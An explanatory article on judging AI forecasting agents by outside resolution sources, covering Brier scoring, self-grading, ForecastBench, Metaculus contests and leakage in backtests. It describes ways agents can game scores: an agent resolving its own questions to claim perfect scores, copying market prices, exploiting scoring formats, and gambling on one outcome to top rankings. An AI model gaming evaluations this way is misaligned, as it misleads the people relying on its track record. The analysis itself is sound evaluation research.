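# Settling an AI agent's predictions and claims by independent sources, and how self-grading fails

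## How an outside source settles an agent's claim

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks and reports on them, usually with a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) at its core. It may claim that a piece of code now works, that a theorem is true, or that a law has an 80% chance of passing by the end of January. Anyone who wants to rely on such claims needs to know how often they turn out to be right, and the answer depends on who or what decides. A claim's resolution is the decision on how the claim or forecast turned out. The resolution source is the record, body, instrument or program that determines this, such as a statistics office for an inflation figure or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) for a theorem. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then turns the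 outcome into a score.

An agent can also settle its own claims. This is self-grading, which includes grading by a copy of the agent or by anything the agent can influence. Schools don't let students mark their own exams, and most of the reasons are obvious, but a few take some arithmetic to see.

### One forecast, from wording to score

Forecasts are the clearest case, because their outcomes are decided outside the agent and known by a set date. The question must first be worded precisely. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that offers forecasting agents, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" (Waymo runs driverless taxis). "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. A usable question specifies which event counts, what document or announcement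 would prove it, and the deadline.

The guide's worked example asks whether a federal law giving NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, authority over automated driving systems will be signed by 31 January 2027. It resolves YES if, by that date, the president signs a bill that explicitly grants the authority. Executive orders, agency rules and state laws do not count. Without these exclusions, both sides could argue that they were right if an agency issued a rule in December. To avoid similar disputes, FutureSearch advises copying the criteria word for word when a question comes from a prediction market, a marketplace where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. A summary tends to leave out the edge cases that decide close calls.

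Suppose an agent researches this question and answers 0.8. This number is only for illustrating the arithmetic. Several such bills have come before Congress since 2017, and none has passed both chambers. The answer needs a time stamp, because a probability that the agent can revise after the news is no longer a forecast. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a strict way to time-stamp forecasts in a live contest for forecasting agents. The agent combines its probabilities with a secret random number and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. It publishes the fingerprint on a public ledger before the deadline. Afterwards it reveals the probabilities and the secret number, and a program checks that they reproduce the fingerprint. This prevents rivals from copying the forecast before it is revealed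 and prevents the agent from changing it.

When the closing date comes, someone consults the resolution source. For the driving law, that is the public record of signed legislation, which should take no judgement to read. *Foresight Arena* draws its questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and its program reads each outcome from Polymarket's own settlement system. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "trustless", which is a little overstated. It stops the organisers from tampering with an outcome, but the contest still uses Polymarket's verdict even if it is wrong.

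Last comes the score. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − x)²

A lower score is better. The forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the president signs in time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if he does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice the modern ones.

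A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster whose 0.8 predictions come true exactly 80% of the time will still score 0.64 on one in five of them. Averaging over many questions helps, and so does comparing the forecaster with a competent rival on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the market price as the rival. If the market stood at 0.6, the agent said 0.8, and the event happened, the market scores 0.16 and the agent 0.04. They calculate that an agent with a true average advantage of 0.02 over the market needs roughly 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing it. In their trial, five language models answered about that many questions each. The best three beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, too little to distinguish from luck.

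### Why honesty pays, and when it stops paying

Brier objected that forecasters could do well under earlier scoring systems by "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score best than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed.

It is easy to check that this one qualifies. Let q be the true chance of the event and p the probability the agent reports. With chance q the score will be (1 − p)², and with chance 1 − q it will be p². The expected score is

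q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term, q(1 − q), depends only on the true chance q, so no choice of p changes it. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. If the true chance is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, reporting 1 gives 0.20, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. An agent does not know q, but the same algebra applies to its best estimate of q, so it expects to do best by reporting that estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

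The proof assumes that the probability q that the question resolves YES stays fixed when the forecast p changes. Brier could rely on this because Weather Bureau forecasts didn't affect the weather. The assumption no longer holds when an agent resolves its own question, because the agent can report 1, declare YES and score 0, the best possible score. It can do this on every question, whatever actually happened, so its perfect average carries no information about its forecasting.

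Partial control over the resolver is enough to distort an agent's incentive to report what it believes. Suppose a resolver answers correctly four times in five, and otherwise answers YES with whatever probability the agent stated. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 then gets its best expected score by reporting 0.9. The same kind of problem arises when an agent can influence the event or the instrument that measures it.

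Self-grading can also fail when the agent is honest. Suppose an agent misreads the criteria of the driving question and thinks that an agency rule counts. It uses the same misreading to make its forecast and to resolve the question, so it records a success where an outside resolver would have caught the mistake.

### Four ways to lose independence

A source is independent if its verdict depends on whether the claim is true, and not on the agent's output, errors, actions or interests. A source can be independent of some of these but not others.

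An outside source may draw on the agent's output, or on the same information the agent used. For example, an agent writes that a company has a new chief executive, a news site repeats the claim, and a fact-checker finds it on the news site. The agent and the checker may also have read the same mistaken press release, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence that the claim is true.

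An outside source may share the agent's errors even if the two have had no contact. Two pupils who learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher will get the same wrong answer in separate rooms, and two language models that learned from much the same text may also make the same mistakes.

The agent may be able to alter what the outside source reports. For example, a child who wants to stay home from school might hold the thermometer against a lamp. The thermometer is accurate and unbiased, but its reading is now useless for judging whether the child has a fever.

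Finally, the source's owner may gain from the verdict. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a forecasting agent's track record is worth money, and that whoever keeps it can report some results and suppress others. The record as a whole can then be misleading even if every published number is correct.

A grader can be free of one of these faults and still have the others. A competitor's language model has no motive to flatter the agent, but it may well share the agent's blind spots. A stranger who writes software tests also has no such motive, and the tests may have none of the blind spots, but the agent can change them if it has write access to the folder where they are stored. Calling a grader "independent" is therefore too vague without specifying in what respect it is independent.

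### What a verdict is worth

Bayes' rule quantifies the loss. The odds that a claim is true after a verdict equal the odds before it, multiplied by the rate at which the grader gives that verdict to true claims and divided by the rate at which it gives that verdict to false ones. In an invented example, a claim is as likely to be true as false. An outside grader says "correct" for 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while a self-grader approves 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones.

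| Who has approved the claim | Odds that it is true | Belief that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The outside grader | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 to 1 | about 83% |
| The outside grader and a second, independent one of equal quality | 4.75 × 4.75 ≈ 22.6 to 1 | about 96% |
| The outside grader and a copy of it | 4.75 × 1 = 4.75 to 1 | about 83% |
| The self-grader alone | 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 to 1 | about 51% |

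The two graders approve true claims at the same rate, so they differ only in how many false claims they approve. A buyer who is told that a grader approves 95% of correct answers therefore also needs to know how many incorrect answers it approves. The self-grader in this example approves 92.5% of all claims, so its approval is weak evidence that a claim is true. It would take 29 independent approvals from the self-grader to shift belief as much as one from the outside grader, and repeated verdicts from the same model are unlikely to be independent. The self-grader's rejections are stronger evidence, but it rejects only 7.5% of claims. It rejects 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a rejection halves the odds that a claim is true and lowers belief to about 33%.

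The copy adds nothing because its verdict is certain to match the first, whether the claim is true or false. The philosopher Zach Barnett, writing on how to combine expert opinions, argues that when we can be certain beforehand that two thinkers will agree, their shared belief carries no more weight than the belief of one of them alone. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by recalling a page of the timetable. He argues that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time if nothing can test the page itself, and compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. His subject was memory and private sensation, but his requirement that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" also applies to an agent's claims.

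A second grader's independence depends on how often it approves false claims that the first grader approved. Two independent graders will still agree most of the time if they are good, because both are usually right. If the second approves 20% of the false claims that the first approved, the same rate as for false claims in general, it is fully independent and belief in the claim rises to 96%. If the two share some blind spots and the second approves 60% of those false claims, while still approving 95% of the true ones, belief reaches only about 88%.

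Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that opinions that depend on one another should not always be discounted. This is consistent with the arithmetic. A follower who is more likely to go along with a correct verdict than with an incorrect one does add evidence, because choosing whom to follow can take judgement. A program that always repeats the first verdict adds no evidence, because it makes no such choice.

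### Leakage, gaming and drift

A score can mislead even when the grader is sound. One cause is leakage, which occurs when the answer, or a clue to it, reaches the agent before scoring. If a pupil finds tomorrow's exam paper in the photocopier, the examiner may correctly mark his answers as right, but the mark no longer measures what he knows. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov raise the same worry about fixed sets of test questions, because a language model may have seen the questions and answers in its training text.

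Gaming means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some of them will hang up on difficult customers. Brier's forecaster who studied the scoring system instead of the weather was also gaming the score.

Drift happens more slowly, as a grader, reward or scale moves away from what it was meant to measure. Clock enthusiasts have a joke about it, and a mailing-list thread called *clock and cannon at noon story* includes a version set in Gibraltar. The gun crew on the Rock fires the noon gun by the watchmaker's clock in the town below, and the watchmaker sets his clock by the gun. In a message that Gupta (2014) quotes in the thread, a reader works out what would follow. If the gun is a mile away, its sound reaches the shop a few seconds late, so the watchmaker finds his clock a few seconds fast every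 day and sets it back. After about ten years, "noon" would come around tea time, even though the clock and gun would have agreed to within a few seconds every day.

People still accept self-grading because it is fast and cheap. A model can mark thousands of its own answers in an afternoon, while human examiners charge for their time and the question about the driving law may stay open until the end of January 2027. Some judgments, such as which of two summaries reads better or whether a research idea is promising, also have no outside answer to look up.

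## ForecastBench and Metaculus: forecasts made before the outcome exists

Asking about something that hasn't happened yet is the surest way to keep an agent from seeing the answer too early. Two contests do this on a large scale. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, ranks AI systems against superforecasters, people who proved unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics. Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities for coming events, holds tournaments between bots and a team of professional forecasters. The agent has no say in how its questions resolve in either contest. It is harder to tell how much of a forecast is the agent's own work, because other people have often already published forecasts of the same event.

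### A round of ForecastBench

Every two weeks the Institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. A program writes half of them by filling in templates from public databases, such as FRED, which holds American economic statistics, and ACLED, which records riots and armed conflict. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether the Cleveland Federal Reserve's figure for expected inflation over 30 years will have risen by a set date. The other 250 questions come from the prediction platforms Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

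The Institute assembles the set ten days before forecasts are due. For a database question, it gives entrants the latest value of the statistic. For a market question, it gives entrants on the main leaderboard the platform's current probability, usually called the market price even though nobody trades on Metaculus. Entrants may use any aid, including web search and combinations of models, and they file their probabilities by the due date. A program then checks for new outcomes every night. Outcomes for database questions come from the database, and each platform settles the questions it posed, including any that its users dispute.

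Entrants who join in different months answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it compares entrants with the market, as *Foresight Arena* does. It subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's, so a negative adjusted score means the entrant did better than the market. Database questions have no market price, so the Institute fits a statistical model that splits each score into one part for the forecaster and one for the question. The overall result gives the market and database halves equal weight.

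The leaderboard shows the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect foresight earns 100, and answering 50% every time earns 50. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers pointed out that it isn't. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − x|), so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect 58 points for saying so and 70 for saying 100%. This matters little on ForecastBench, which averages the Brier scores of hundreds of questions before taking the square root. The ranking is therefore the same as under the Brier score, and forecasters gain almost nothing by exaggerating.

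New entrants wait 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard because Bastani and colleagues found that estimating performance reliably takes about that long. A preliminary board shows results after about ten days but covers only database questions.

### Parity with forecasts from 2024

In the first published comparison, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported that expert forecasters beat the best language model, with a p-value below 0.001. This means that if the two sides were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur less than 0.1% of the time. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' progress and expected them to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

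A few months before that date, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and has several models forecast before another model produces the final number. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

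All of these p-values are far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they don't rule out equal accuracy. They don't show that the two sides are equal either, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautioned that many of the confidence intervals overlap, and it considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It noted that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time.

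Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made this last point its main objection in *Not So Fast*, a reply published eight days later. It objects that improving machines are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to revise. They usually argue in teams and update as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites trial evidence that teams forecast better than individuals. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute concedes the central fact. "Parity with superforecasters" means parity with forecasts that some superforecasters made on one occasion two years earlier, about different events.

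The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would update the outdated baseline. But if the superforecasters again answer only once and on their own, the other half of Good Judgment's objection will still apply. Good Judgment has said it expects such a round merely to "reset the clock".

### What copying the price is worth

Bastani and colleagues found it odd that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all models on market questions in the 2025 results, although several newer models had entered by then. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Staying close to the market price is a good tactic because market prices are accurate, but it reveals very little about whether GPT-4.5 can forecast.

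Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis that sets out how to recompute its figures from the Institute's public data, worked out what the tactic earns. Call an entrant's average adjusted score on market questions *a*. To put it on the 0–100 scale, the program adds back *C*, the market's own average Brier score across the pool of questions:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + a))

On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.0769, so an entrant who submitted the market price from the due date would have *a* = 0 and an index of 72.26. Entrants don't receive that price. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had an average Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the due-date price. Adding the difference of 0.0076 under the square root gives 70.93, the index for an entrant who only copies the price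 in the prompt.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The Institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's leading entry | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from an experiment the Institute runs routinely. It gives its own models the same questions twice, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs in 30 runs. The price helped in 29 of the runs, and the median gain was 15.66 points. Without the price, the models did barely better than answering 50% to every question. Their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself when they were given it, so whatever reasoning they added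 made the forecast worse on average. These are plain models without web search, so their results may be a poor guide to how Cassi's system would do without a price. Nobody has published such a comparison for an outside entry.

Dominus also tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its average could have varied by chance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the flagged results to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better.

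Dominus describes these 442 as worse than the price they were shown, which slightly overstates the case. The test uses the adjusted score, which compares entrants with the fresher price from the due date, so an entrant who copied the price in the prompt would also come out behind, by 0.0076 on average. Comparing entries with the copier's score of 70.93 is fairer. Even then, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%), many of them built with search tools and several models, could have done as well or better by returning the price the organisers supplied.

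The same detail limits the finding that nobody beat the market to the price on the due date. An entry might pass a test against the older price. Two entries came close even against the due-date price, which is the harder test. Cassi's had an uncorrected p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median had one of 0.017. Dominus estimates that luck alone would put about two entries there, but also argues that these two should be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but weaker for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for its high place on the same leaderboard.

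### Matching humans by repeating them

A market price pools the judgment of the people who trade or forecast on the platform. An agent that repeats that price will be about as accurate as those people, so a report that the agent "matches human forecasters" mostly compares humans with humans. Although the outcome is independent of the agent, the agent's forecast depends on the crowd, so the score can't show how much the agent contributed unless someone subtracts the crowd's contribution.

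The superforecasters also had the market price. Dominus quotes a rationale in which one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Two forecasters who start from the same number and adjust it slightly will get similar scores, even if their skill differs. This makes parity on the market half easier to reach than if each forecaster started from nothing.

Copying can't explain everything, though. Cassi's entry scores 5.67 points above the copier and 4.3 points above a hypothetical copier that used the live price on the last day, so either it adds information beyond the price or it has been lucky. Some other entries match the market more closely. Among the top 30, one anonymous system came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another did so on 58%. Dominus acknowledges that this doesn't prove they copied, since a good forecaster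 working alone would often land near a good price.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and it wrote in its reasons for the April 2026 forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". This fits the pattern on ForecastBench, but the test covered only a handful of decisions, and the meetings had already taken place, so information about the outcomes could have leaked to the system.

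This matters most to someone who wants to use such an agent. A company that asks whether its main supplier will go bankrupt has no Polymarket price to look up, so it would need the agent to forecast well without one, an ability that the market half of ForecastBench has trouble isolating. Leaving the price out of the prompt would help only with agents that can't search. Bastani and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a capable agent could find the relevant market unprompted and would do better to use the current price than the one it was given.

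The Institute's publications confirm most of the mechanics Dominus describes. Bastani and colleagues describe the ten-day-old price and the use of the market's Brier score to measure difficulty, and Kučinskas and colleagues published the index formula. Dominus found the choice of the due-date price in the benchmark's public code and reports that the Institute confirmed it uses that price because entrants on the main leaderboard have tools and could look it up. The Institute had also disclosed the copying by GPT-4.5, the advantage of models that see the crowd's forecast, and the overlap between confidence intervals. Dominus generously credits the Institute with disclosing every effect first, but the list that follows that claim omits the effect described next.

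### Why the superforecasters' score fell

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' index on market questions at 80.3 and the nearest AI's at 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had dropped to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since April.

The cause is the term *C* in the formula. The superforecasters' adjusted score is an average over the 57 resolved market questions from their round. On those questions their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so *a* remains −0.0173. *C* is an average over the whole growing pool of questions, and it rose by 36.9% in four months as the pool became harder.

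| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score, *C* | about 0.056 | about 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score, *a* | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.31 | 72.26 |

Since *C* is the same for everyone, it doesn't affect the ranking on any given day. But the scale drifted over time, so scores from different dates can't be compared directly. Between April and August, the leading AI's adjusted score before rescaling improved from about +0.002, slightly worse than the market, to −0.022, while the humans' score didn't change. The rescaled figures hide most of that progress. They show the best AI rising only from 75.8 to 76.6 and the humans losing 4.7 points, which could be misread as the humans getting worse.

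The adjustment may not make 57 questions from 2024 comparable with the thousands that AI entries have answered since, because it assumes that a given margin over the market is equally hard to achieve on every question. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is close to 50%, and that half of all market questions are priced within five points of 0 or 100%. A forecaster who happened to get many uncertain questions would therefore look better. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changes their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction doesn't test whether the markets themselves were easier to beat in 2024 than in 2026, which only humans forecasting now could settle.

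### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Humans are forecasting on Metaculus now. Its contest began in 2024, and Metaculus (2026) relaunched it in February 2026 as FutureEval, with $175,000 a year in prizes for developers whose bots compete. Metaculus issues the questions, annuls the defective ones and publishes the resolutions. It takes the answers from outside records where it can. For example, it used figures from the US Energy Information Administration to resolve a question on the average American petrol price in April 2026 at $4.103 a gallon. Metaculus also enters 65 bots of its own, so it resolves questions that its own bots have forecast. Those bots don't compete for the prize money, and Metaculus has little room to favour them when the answer is a published petrol price.

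Metaculus reports that its Spring 2026 season had 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 99 of them. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them to prevent copying. A bot with web search could still look for prices on other platforms.

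Metaculus then compares two teams. It chooses the ten best bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so that a lucky run on the shared questions can't earn a bot its place. On yes-or-no questions each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability).

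A positive score means the bots did better than the professionals, and zero means a tie. If the bots forecast an event at 80%, the professionals forecast it at 90%, and it happens, the bots score about −11.8.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
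| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

An average of −20 on yes-or-no questions means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one per cent. Wilson (2026) still headlined the season as a win for the professionals in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, but a p-value of 0.935 means the result was very close to a tie. In July, Good Judgment said that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin". That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025 but was out of date by September, when Metaculus published the Spring results. Metaculus had projected in February that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

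Individually, the professionals still do better than the bots. In the Summer season, four of them finished ahead of every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in Spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Some developers exploited the scoring to gain points without forecasting any better, even though the resolution source was sound. Metaculus sometimes used a continuous scale for questions whose answer could only be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Bots that submit their forecasts by program could put all their probability on the whole numbers and none in between, a spiky shape that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Humans, who draw their curves on a screen, could hardly do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete scale when it finds them.

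### The Metaculus Cup

The clearest AI victory so far came in a looser contest, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with about fifty questions that anyone can enter. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

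With only fifty questions, one season's winner probably had some luck. The human entrants are also volunteers, who may not include the world's best forecasters. The scoring favours whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which rewards persistence as well as judgment. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Cup, but Metaculus notes that it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in that group, while most of the entrants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Persistence alone can't explain a first place, since Liang's system also beat the entrants who answered most of the questions. Still, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, compares strong AI showings in the Cup to "exhibition results", even though its author works with Preseen,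 an AI company that had come third in the previous Cup and had good reason to claim more.

These qualifications are often left out. By November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, described AI forecasters as able to "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, with ForecastBench and the Cup as examples. "Equal" is fair for questions that resolve within a few months, and the evidence for it is better on Metaculus than on ForecastBench because the humans on Metaculus were forecasting the same events at the same time. The evidence for "beat" is one Cup and a ForecastBench lead that the Institute itself calls parity.

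Developers value these contests because the outcomes don't exist yet when bots make their forecasts, but this also makes the contests slow. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the September Cup, treats outside leaderboards as its definitive test because they "leave no room for grading our own work". It also calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". A developer who changes a bot's instructions may wait weeks or months to learn whether the change helped, so FutureSearch did most of its development on questions that had already resolved.

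## Backtests: scoring forecasts about events that have already happened

In a backtest, a developer picks a past date, restricts the agent to what people knew by then, and asks it about events that have happened since. If the date is 1 October 2025, for example, the agent might forecast whether a strike will begin before the end of that year. The outcome is already on record, so the developer can change the agent's instructions and see the same day, instead of months later, whether its forecasts improved.

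An agent has no more control over the outcomes in a backtest than in a live contest. But it is hard to keep the answers from leaking to the agent, because they are now on the web and in the training text of newer models, and even the choice of questions can hint at them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) reported several kinds of leaks in published backtests, although they could not prove that any particular result would have been worse without them.

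### How the answer gets in

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a developer building a backtest in 2025 can include the question with the answer "no". But an agent that knows the backtest was built in 2025 can infer the answer without knowing anything about her health. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a question already settled in 2025 could only have the answer "no".

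The same reasoning works in reverse for "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If that question has already resolved, the answer must be "yes", because "no" can't be confirmed until 2036. The question comes from a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in it had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer once the agent knew they had resolved. Developers can fix this by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, but this leaves them with fewer questions.

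Agents that search the web are harder to confine to information from before the event. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo let users limit results to a period, but sites can update a page without changing its stated date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September 2024. They still got a page, dated 14 January, that mentioned the prize.

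Even old pages that nobody has updated can leak information through their search ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. The search engine ranks old pages with a present-day algorithm, so an agent can learn from the ranking which of thousands of old topics are about to matter. An older or simpler search method avoids this leak but finds less. Some developers filter out pages that obviously contain later information, but filters miss some of them. Filters may also remove pages that pointed to the wrong answer before someone updated them, which makes the agent's task easier than it was at the time.

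A model's training data can also leak outcomes into a backtest. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, mainly to warn users that later information may be missing, so the date doesn't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model answered that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that Biden had met Xi on 15 November. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. The instructions that a company sends to its model with every conversation can leak outcomes too. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

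A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, provided nobody updates the model's instructions afterwards. But using the release date leaves little time for questions to resolve before a newer model replaces the one being tested, so the test can only measure short-range forecasting.

Some developers get more questions by having a language model write them from news reports. One such question, from a dataset by Dai, Teehan and Ren, is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in October unless they already knew something. At face value the answer is "almost certainly not", but a forecaster who has noticed that the questions come from news reports should say "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they acknowledge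 that this is a subjective judgment.

They also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer such questions from the wording alone, without any news. It chose the correct option out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would give 50%, the same approach reached only 55% and 59%. The wording of those questions therefore contained much less information about the answers, probably because people wrote them before the outcome was known.

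Missing questions can also distort a backtest. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in the first quarter of 2025, the correct answer is zero, but the backtest may omit the question because there was little news about the company by the third quarter to base it on.

### Betting everything on one guess

A backtest can rank agents misleadingly even if no information about the outcomes leaks to them. Suppose several agents have only the information available in September 2024 and must answer a hundred questions about American policy in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest agent estimates the probabilities under each winner and averages them, weighted by each candidate's chance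 of winning. An agent that instead assumes one candidate will win has a roughly even chance of scoring very well on dozens of questions, and otherwise it scores badly on all of them.

Paleka and colleagues show why this pays with a series of coin flips. First, a hidden fair coin decides whether the flips will come up heads two thirds of the time or one third. Three forecasters who cannot see the hidden coin then state a probability of heads for each flip. The original example uses a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same order:

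| Probability of heads on every flip | Average score if heads are favoured | Average score if tails are favoured | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who says 1/2 is honest and has the best score on average, but over a long series one of the other two will almost certainly come first. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty in a forecaster who wants the best average score, but not in one who only wants to finish first. Prizes and sales tend to go to whoever finishes first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest among humans said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning".

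An agent can do this unintentionally. If a developer tests thirty models with different political leanings, some will happen to lean towards the winner, and their high rankings will overstate their skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend running several backtests with different starting dates, so that a single election can't decide all the results.

### Replacing the web with an archive

Three tests from 2026 deal with the search problem by giving agents a fixed archive instead of the live web. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. Its 216 questions are resolved Polymarket questions. Each has its own cutoff, no later than the day before the market closed, and the archive returns only what users wrote before that cutoff.

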